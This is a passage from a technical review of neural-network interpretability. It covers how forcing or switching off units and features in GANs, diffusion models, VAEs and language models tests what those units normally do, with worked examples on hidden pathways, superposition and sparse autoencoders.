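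These figures come from pictures that strongly activated the artefact units, so ordinary pictures would probably improve less. Choosing pictures this way also makes the random units a weak baseline, because many of them may have been barely active. A fairer comparison would use equally active units that nobody had flagged.

Bau and colleagues also tried to find artefact units automatically. For each unit, they took the 10,000 pictures out of 200,000 that activated it most and used FID to compare them with real photographs. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were also on the list made by hand.

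Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* that this approach can give a bad score to a unit that draws a realistic but unusual kind of church, because the unit's pictures differ from the collection as a whole. One unit in a church generator had the fifth-worst score in its layer, but its pictures looked natural.

They instead trained a classifier on 2,000 generated pictures that people had labelled as normal or defective. A heat map of what influenced the classifier gave a rough outline of each defect, and they computed the IoU between this outline and each unit's map. In their final method, they did not switch the best-matching units off but weakened them in several successive layers. These are the FID scores for 1,000 defective pictures from each generator:

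| | Churches | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective pictures, unchanged | 46.95 | 61.17 | 36.16 |
| Random units off | 53.43 | 67.46 | 42.10 |
| Worst units by FID off | 40.66 | 48.48 | 44.37 |
| Units matching the defects off | 32.82 | 44.93 | 35.40 |
| Matching units weakened in several layers | 23.96 | 40.71 | 34.71 |
| Normal pictures, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.15 | 29.80 |

The multi-layer method did best on all three and brought the church pictures close to normal. On faces, choosing units by FID made the pictures worse than choosing them at random. People judged about half of the pictures repaired by the multi-layer method to be normal.

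Defects, like objects, depend on groups of units. Switching off the 20 best-matching units did not fix one kind of texture error because they did not include all the units that caused it, but switching off a hand-picked set of 15 did. Switching off more units removed more of a stain on one picture but also damaged the trees and the church. Some repairs to faces removed glasses along with the defect. Perhaps the classifier had learned to associate glasses with bad pictures, in which case some of the "defective" units draw a normal but less common object.

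### Artefacts and narrowly active neurons

Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, look for defects without labels or real photographs. They noticed that neurons (each one position in one channel) in defective regions are often active only for a narrow range of codes, and they call such neurons locally activated.

To measure this, they change one number in the code at a time and find how far it can move up or down before the neuron's activation reaches zero. Let p_R and p_L be these two distances, with p_L negative, and let s_R and s_L be the average slopes of the activation between the starting point and each end. The curvature is

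C = (s_R − s_L) / (p_R − p_L),

which they average over all the numbers in the code. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2. If it reaches zero after a move of 1 in either direction, the slopes are −2 and 2, and C is −2. If it takes a move of 10, the slopes are −0.2 and 0.2, and C is −0.02. The first neuron is active in a much narrower range, and its curvature is 100 times as large.

A locally activated unit may still be active often, because it could also be on in many other small regions of the code space. But the two ideas are consistent, since PGGAN images with many rarely active units were also more likely to have defects.

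Jeong and colleagues scored 10,000 pictures from each of seven generators by local activation and compared the 1,000 highest-scoring pictures with random ones. For all seven generators, the high-scoring pictures were less realistic, measured by their distance from real photographs in another network's features. This is good evidence that measuring local activation can detect poor pictures.

Weakening the 100 units with the highest average curvature made the pictures more realistic in five generators but less realistic in the PGGAN bedroom and church generators. In those two, either the units were not the main cause of the defects, or they also helped to draw normal parts of the scene. A unit can therefore be useful for detecting a defect even when switching it off does not improve the picture.

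Jeong and colleagues suggest that training produces these neurons. If a neuron makes the discriminator classify pictures as fake, training reduces the neuron's activation for the codes that produce those pictures, so the range of codes where it is active shrinks. Defects could then come from ranges that had not fully disappeared when training ended. Their calculation covers only a simplified GAN, and they say the full explanation remains open.

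### Adding and removing objects in diffusion models

Recent work applies similar tests to diffusion models, but usually to features found by a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. Each pattern, or feature, can involve many units. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) reports that turning individual features on or off in SDXL Turbo changes the image in ways people can interpret.

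*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) comes closest to GAN Dissection. Baker uses segmentation to find features that are more active on an object than elsewhere, then tests whether the same features can be used to remove and insert the object. When Baker removed objects using strengths chosen by trial and error, a classifier no longer recognised the object in 83% of pictures but still recognised 99.5% of the other objects.

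Later layers can affect whether an edit succeeds. To remove an object, Baker chose the strength with a method that needs less computation. It increased the strength until a simple classifier detected the object at no more than 5% of the relevant positions in the edited layer, or until the strength reached a preset limit. The object was still recognisable in 32% of the finished pictures. Baker notes that later layers and the text prompt can restore a removed object. In the church GAN, later layers could cancel an added object.

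The evidence on insertion is harder to interpret. Baker compares how much the classifier's score changes for the inserted object with the average change for 19 other objects. The best ratio was 2.6, so the edits affected the intended object more than the others on average, but the ratio doesn't measure how many pictures gained a recognisable object.

Choosing how strongly to amplify features is also a problem when placing objects. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to confine an object to one quarter of a picture by amplifying the object's features there and setting them to zero elsewhere. The same strength did not work well for every object, so if an object fails to appear at one strength, its features may still be able to produce it at another.

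## Does a forced change show a unit's normal role?

A forced change does not by itself show a unit's normal role. If glasses appear when a researcher forces a unit on, then forcing that unit can cause glasses to appear in that decoder's images. Concluding that the unit represents glasses, or helps to draw them when nobody interferes, requires three more assumptions: the later layers responded to the forced value in their usual way, an equally large change to other units would not have the same effect, and a single unit is a sensible part of the decoder to study. Each assumption can fail, but researchers can at least partly test all of them.

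### How unusual is the forced value?

The experiments described so far used four main kinds of forced value, listed here from the most to the least ordinary:

| Forced value | Experiment | Does the unit take this value normally? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from another generated picture | Hybrid faces (Besserve and colleagues) | Yes, on that picture |
| Average where the object is present | Doors in churches (Bau and colleagues) | Usually something close to it |
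| Highest value in training | Some altered faces (Das and colleagues) | Only on the most extreme image |
| Twice the highest value | Digits and clothes (Das and colleagues) | Never on the training images |

The order is only approximate. If a unit is at 0 for half of all doors and at 4 for the other half, its average of 2 may never occur. Copying a value from a donor picture has a different drawback when the unit is rarely active. If a unit is on in 1% of pictures, 99% of randomly chosen donors supply a zero, so the researcher has to look for one in which the unit is on.

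The effect of an unusual value also depends on the layers that follow. In the digit decoder, doubling the maximum exaggerates the unit's normal contribution but cannot activate other hidden units, because only the output layer follows. In a face decoder, an extreme value could activate later units that are not used to draw ordinary faces.

### Ordinary values, abnormal combination

Copying a value from another picture doesn't completely solve the problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping individual values between ordinary states will eventually produce an abnormal one.

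Their simplest case has two units whose ordinary values fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 (about 1.41) from the centre, so it falls outside the circle. The network never produces this pair, even though each value is ordinary on its own.

The same thing happens with almost any other shape. The exception is a box with its sides parallel to the axes, because it contains every combination of its units' values. Besserve and colleagues call the units modules in that case.

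Grant and colleagues also tested three common ways of changing a language model's activations. With all three, the altered activations differed more from ordinary ones than two samples of ordinary activations differed from each other. They point out that the results can still be right, because later layers may ignore the difference. If a later layer uses only the sum of two units, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 has no effect on it, however unusual the new pair of values is.

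### Hidden pathways

An abnormal state does matter when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in normal operation. Grant and colleagues give a small example in which four early values feed three ReLU units. The network outputs "A" if the three units' activations sum to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. For a face decoder, A could stand for glasses and B for no glasses.

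To turn B into A, they take the average of the two A inputs, subtract the average of the two B inputs, and add the difference to each B input:

| Input | Early values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
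| B, first case, changed | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, changed | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both changes give the expected answer. The first does so entirely through unit 3, which never fires for ordinary input, while the second works through unit 1, which also fires for an ordinary A. A researcher who looked only at the answers would think both changes had worked in the same way.

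A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, which depends on an extra context value. Normally, C never appears when that value is below 1. After the change to the first B input, C appears from 0.75 upwards. Researchers would see this side effect if they tested at 0.9, but not at 0.5. Similarly, forcing a unit could look harmless on one face and distort another.

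A hidden pathway is a problem only for someone who wants to know how the decoder normally draws glasses. Das and colleagues wanted pictures that the decoder would not make unaided, and a hidden pathway may even be useful for that.

### Can researchers keep the changes ordinary?

Some methods use training to find the best change to make. Grant and colleagues tested adding a penalty to this training that pulls the altered activations towards the average of ordinary activations with the intended properties. In a language model with seven billion weights, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to ordinary ones, and the change still gave the intended answer as often. In an artificial task, the penalty alone cut the distance between altered and ordinary activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the changes also worked better on kinds of example left out of training. Grant and colleagues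 warn that smaller distances reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't rule them out.

Their own small network also reveals a problem with the check they suggest, which is to move an altered state to the nearest mixture of ordinary A inputs and see whether the answer is still A. In the first case it is not, and they take this as confirmation that the hidden pathway was responsible. But the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A inputs, and it leaves all three units at zero. The second case has the same nearest mixture, so it would also fail the check, even though it used an ordinary route. An average of ordinary states can itself be abnormal, so forcing units to their average values also requires caution.

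Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect hidden pathways after the fact. They planted such pathways in four language models and ran about 1.4 million interventions in all. The planted units were silent on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. Switching the units off again showed exactly which interventions had depended on them.

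Distance from ordinary activity was a poor warning sign. Liu and Chen scored each method by how often it ranked a success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine success, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing. Successes through the planted pathway were often closer to ordinary activity at the point of intervention. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task.

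A better test looks at the later layers. Liu and Chen hold each later unit within the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, and measure how much of the answer disappears:

share lost = (margin before − margin after) / typical margin.

The margin is how strongly the model favours one answer over the other, and a negative result counts as zero. If the margin falls from 4 to 1 and a typical margin is 5, the share lost is (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. The best version of this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their range. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. A more elaborate version helped in some models, but Liu and Chen regard this case as unsolved.

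The same test could work on a face decoder. A researcher would force the chosen units on, keep every later unit within its range for ordinary pictures of people with glasses, and check whether the glasses still appear. The test requires a later hidden layer, so it wouldn't apply to the third layer of the digit decoder, where hidden pathways aren't a concern.

It is not known how common hidden pathways are in image decoders. In unmodified language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later units leaving their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task and one kind of intervention, which was constrained to avoid the direction that normally carries the answer.

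Liu and Chen also found that interventions optimised for success tend to work through hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, they trained an intervention on models whose planted pathways pushed individual units out of range. Those pathways accounted for most of the result in 81% to 100% of the intervention's successes. The same problem could affect GAN Dissection, because Bau and colleagues originally chose units by optimising their causal effect. The risk is probably smaller there, since the search could only adjust how strongly existing units were forced towards an average value. In their 2020 version, they avoided the problem by choosing the units that best matched the object, without considering the effect of forcing them.

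### Is it the unit or the size of the change?

Even if the later layers work normally, the effect may not be specific to the chosen units. A large enough change to almost any part of a face decoder will alter the face, and some of these alterations will look like attributes a viewer can name. The basic control is to force random units by the same amount, as the MambaVision study did when it compared removals with equally large disturbances.

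A researcher comparing the chosen units with random ones has to decide what to match. Matching the size of the change within the layer tests whether the chosen units have more influence than others. Matching the size of the change in the pixels tests whether they have a different kind of influence, which is more relevant to a claim about glasses. Suppose the chosen units change the picture by 5 and the random ones by 2. Strengthening the random units to reach 5 may push them far outside their usual range, so it would be safer to weaken the chosen units to 2 and check whether glasses still appear.

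Raising a unit's value gradually gives more information than testing a single setting. If glasses begin to appear at half the unit's normal maximum and darken as the value rises, the unit could well contribute to ordinary glasses. If they appear only above that maximum, the unit can't normally produce them alone, though it might still help other units produce them. The unit's value on ordinary pictures with glasses is also useful evidence. If it is usually 0.1 on those pictures but has to reach 1.5 before glasses appear, the unit probably isn't what draws them.

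Switching a unit off is a useful converse test. For this, the researcher needs pictures that already have glasses and on which the unit is already on. The combinations suggest different roles:

| | Switching off removes glasses | Switching off leaves glasses |
|---|---|---|
| **Forcing on adds glasses** | The unit normally helps to draw glasses | Other units can cover for it, or the forced effect is artificial |
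| **Forcing on adds nothing** | The unit is needed but cannot draw glasses alone | There is no sign of a role in drawing glasses |

The top right result is the hardest to interpret, and it may be common because decoders have so much redundancy. Switching off larger groups of similar units could help explain it. If the glasses disappear once enough of these units are off, but remain when equally large random groups are off, redundancy is the likely explanation.

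Measuring how reliably a unit produces an effect takes many pictures. If a unit adds glasses to ten out of ten randomly chosen faces, its true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 out of 100, the lower limit rises to about 97%. The faces have to be chosen at random, because we can learn almost nothing about the rate from ten successes picked out of a larger set.

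A general claim about decoders also needs several training runs. Unit 12 in one run doesn't correspond to unit 12 in the next, so researchers must check whether each run produces *some* unit with the same role. *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (Bau, 2021) offers some support from an image classifier. Three repeats from different random starting weights had similar numbers of units that matched visual concepts. This comparison doesn't show what happens when someone forces those units on.

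### Ninety VAEs, tested mostly through the code

Roy (2025), in *Causal Intervention Framework for Variational Auto Encoder Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested interventions on VAEs from repeated training runs. The 2026 revision covers six types of VAE and five image collections, with three random starts for each pairing, or 90 runs in total. Its main results are about entries of the latent code rather than hidden units.

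Roy moves one entry of the code from −3 to 3, leaves the others alone, and measures the average size of the change in the picture:

effect of entry i = average of ‖D(z) − D(z with entry i changed)‖,

where D is the decoder. Averaging over the ten entries gives one effect score per VAE. The disentanglement score is of the kind used in the StyleSpace study. This table compares a standard VAE with a β-VAE, which puts four times as much weight on the penalty on the code:

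| Images | Effect, standard | Effect, β-VAE | Disentanglement, standard | Disentanglement, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (simple flat shapes) | 8.2 | 5.0 | 0.100 | 0.305 |
| 3DShapes (coloured solids) | 22.8 | 18.8 | 0.669 | 0.805 |
| CelebA (faces) | 15.9 | 14.9 | 0.099 | 0.087 |
| SmallNORB (toys) | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.268 | 0.223 |

On dSprites and 3DShapes, the β-VAE had better disentanglement but weaker effects. Across the types of VAE with continuous codes, the scores for disentanglement and effect strength correlated at −0.95 and −0.98 on these two collections, though each correlation rests on only four or five points. On faces and toys, the two scores were not significantly correlated, and the β-VAE did worse on both. The fifth collection gave no usable disentanglement scores. Roy concludes that the trade-off holds on all five collections, but the results support it only on dSprites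 and 3DShapes.

The sixth type, VQ-VAE, replaces each part of the code with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Its effect score was only 0.17 on dSprites and about 2 on three other collections, but 9.4 on 3DShapes. Roy explains that the replacement step absorbs small changes, because a slightly altered value is replaced with the same entry as before. The low scores therefore mean that this intervention often fails to change the code, not that the code is unimportant. Roy suggests swapping one entry in the list for another instead.

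Roy also patches hidden neurons by copying one neuron's value from another image, as Besserve and colleagues did with groups of channels. But Roy acknowledges that this part of the study has no summary score, so the 90 runs provide much less evidence about forcing hidden units than a reader might expect from their number.

Roy measures how hidden layers respond when the input changes, comparing, for example, which units respond to a new shape and which respond to a new size. On 3DShapes, the patterns were nearly the same in most convolutional layers, and clear differences appeared mainly in the layer that produces the code. This could mean that few hidden units specialise in one property, or that the same highly variable units respond most to any change in the image.

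In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) corrected the strength of the original test by moving each entry by up to three of its own standard deviations. In the original test, an entry with a standard deviation of 0.1 would be 30 standard deviations from its average at a value of 3. (The paper gives 300, apparently by dividing by the variance.) If the decoder responds linearly, the original test overstates this entry's effect tenfold. Errors that large should be rare in a well-trained VAE, because the penalty pushes each entry's overall spread towards 1, but it is still right to match the strength of a change to normal variation, and this applies equally to hidden units.

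The follow-up mainly tested VAEs for tables of data, such as records with several kinds of measurement. These models' internal responses to different groups of features were only about half as distinct as those in image VAEs. The β-VAE's average effect was much weaker on tables (0.043) than on images (0.133), and weaker effects were associated with poorer reconstruction. Results from image decoders evidently don't necessarily apply to decoders for other data.

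### Are single units the right pieces?

A unit with a real and repeatable effect may still be the wrong part of the network to study. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, so each unit has to help represent several concepts.

For example, a layer with four units could represent six attributes by using a different pair of units for each:

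| Attribute | Units on |
|---|---|
| Glasses | 1 and 2 |
| Hat | 1 and 3 |
| Beard | 1 and 4 |
| Earrings | 2 and 3 |
| Fringe | 2 and 4 |
| Smile | 3 and 4 |

Forcing unit 1 on alone might add faint traces of glasses, a hat and a beard, or nothing at all if the next layer responds only to pairs. Forcing units 1 and 2 on together adds glasses. Coding each attribute as a pair of units works as long as attributes are rare enough to appear one at a time, because a smiling person with glasses would have all four units on, the same pattern as a person with a hat and a fringe. No single unit represents glasses, although three of the six attributes depend on unit 1.

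Mixed roles are also hard to measure. The first version of Roy's study classed 27% to 59% of the units in the code layer as responding to a single factor, depending on the type of VAE. After a change in method, the revised version classes all of them that way, on every image collection. The score in the first version is

(sum of squared responses) / (sum of responses)² × number of factors.

A unit with equal responses of 1 to five factors scores 5/25 × 5 = 1, while a unit that responds to only one of the five scores 5. Roy reads a score of 1 as a response to only one factor. If the revised version uses the same formula, its scores of about 1 mean that the units respond about equally to all the factors, not to just one as Roy concludes.

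### Units against random mixtures

If units had no special status, a random mixture of them should be as easy to interpret as a single unit. Bau tested this on a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes. He replaced the units with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation that loses no information. For example, rotating two units, a and b, could give 0.71(a + b) and 0.71(a − b), from which the next layer can recover both values.

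The classifier's answers would stay exactly the same after the rotation, but the number of different visual concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls. This is strong evidence against the idea that any direction in a layer looks meaningful if examined closely enough.

The result is less decisive for decoders because Bau compared units with mixtures in a classifier rather than a generator, and measured how well activity matched concepts, not what happened when units were forced on. Units matched concepts better than random mixtures did, but a carefully chosen mixture could still match a concept better than any single unit. The number of matching units also depends on training. A version of the classifier trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations and is standard in DCGAN, had far fewer matching units despite similar accuracy.

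### Painting with all the channels at once

In *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, Herdt and Maass (2024) copy the values of every channel at one position of a generated picture to other positions, so they don't have to choose units. These values form an activation vector, and pasting a vector from a patch of fur can produce fur elsewhere. They copy existing vectors because a random one is likely to be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

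They contrast this with the door units that Bau and colleagues switched on, which had almost no visible effect in the sky. Replacing every channel removes the sky's own activations at that position, so nothing there can suppress the new object. But a vector copied from a door may also carry information about the surrounding wall, so if this method succeeds, we still can't tell whether the door had failed because the sky suppressed it or because a wall was missing.

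The method works well for some structures and badly for others. Herdt and Maass took vectors from 2,048 pictures and pasted each one both over the whole layer and in small separate blocks. A fur vector pasted over the whole layer filled the picture convincingly, but an eye vector produced a single stretched eye with fur around it. Pasting the eye vector in small blocks produced a grid of normal eyes. In that generator, an eye seems to depend on contrast between neighbouring positions. If so, neither a channel nor a vector at one position fully represents an eye.

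Herdt and Maass's pictures of stained tissue also show how ordinary vectors can form an abnormal combination. The fully trained generator makes each picture in one stain, but pasting together vectors from different pictures can produce one picture with several stains. They think this could be useful for testing other models on unusual combinations.

In StyleGAN2, the result depends on style parameters in later layers as well as on the pasted vector. Herdt and Maass hope to paint structures into any context, but they show examples and don't count how often this succeeds.

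### Do sparse autoencoders find the true pieces?

Sparse autoencoders are the most popular attempt to undo superposition. They rewrite a layer as a sum of a few learned features. *One-Step is Enough* and Baker's study used them on image generators. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies them to image recognition models such as CLIP and DINOv2, and treats each feature as a hypothesis to test with controlled changes.

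However, the features are not a unique list of parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same layers of language models. The larger ones added features that the smaller ones had missed, but they also merged simpler features into combinations.

Leask and colleagues explain the merging with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger autoencoder can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards having few active features, which favours the nine features even though they contain no new information. In a real example, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

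In a face generator, a small autoencoder might have separate features for glasses and beards, while a larger one also has a feature for bearded men with glasses. Forcing on either the glasses feature or the combined feature could add glasses, so the experiment wouldn't show which one the generator actually uses. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task.

In the sparse autoencoders that Zhang and Wang tested on language models, features that supplied a large share of the total activation tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant. Across these autoencoders, the ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total, and over 30% in some cases. Hidden units have the advantage of being set by the decoder's training, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a second model whose size researchers must choose.

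### Where the evidence for units is strong

These objections apply more strongly to some experiments than to others. The case for a normal role is strongest when setting the units to ordinary values consistently produces a specific effect, switching them off has the opposite effect, and changing randomly chosen units does neither.

Forced changes to the tree and door units in the church generator come close to showing the units' normal roles. Switching off the tree units removed many of the trees but left the buildings in place. Bau compares this with a story by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, in which a surgeon removes a man's "mother neurons" and the man can no longer describe his mother, though he can still describe her red dress. A general disturbance would be unlikely to remove trees so selectively. The door units also have a specific effect, and the generator could plausibly reach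 their forced values on its own.

Superposition doesn't undermine this result either, because the claim is about a group of 20 units. Even if some of them also help to draw windows or arches, they can still have a normal role in drawing doors, as units 1 and 2 do for glasses in the four-unit example. The main missing tests are a comparison with random units that change the picture by the same amount and a check that the later layers stay within their usual range.

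Das and colleagues produced glasses by forcing units on, which supports only the claim that those units *can* add glasses to some faces. To show that the units normally do so, a researcher would also need the switching-off test.
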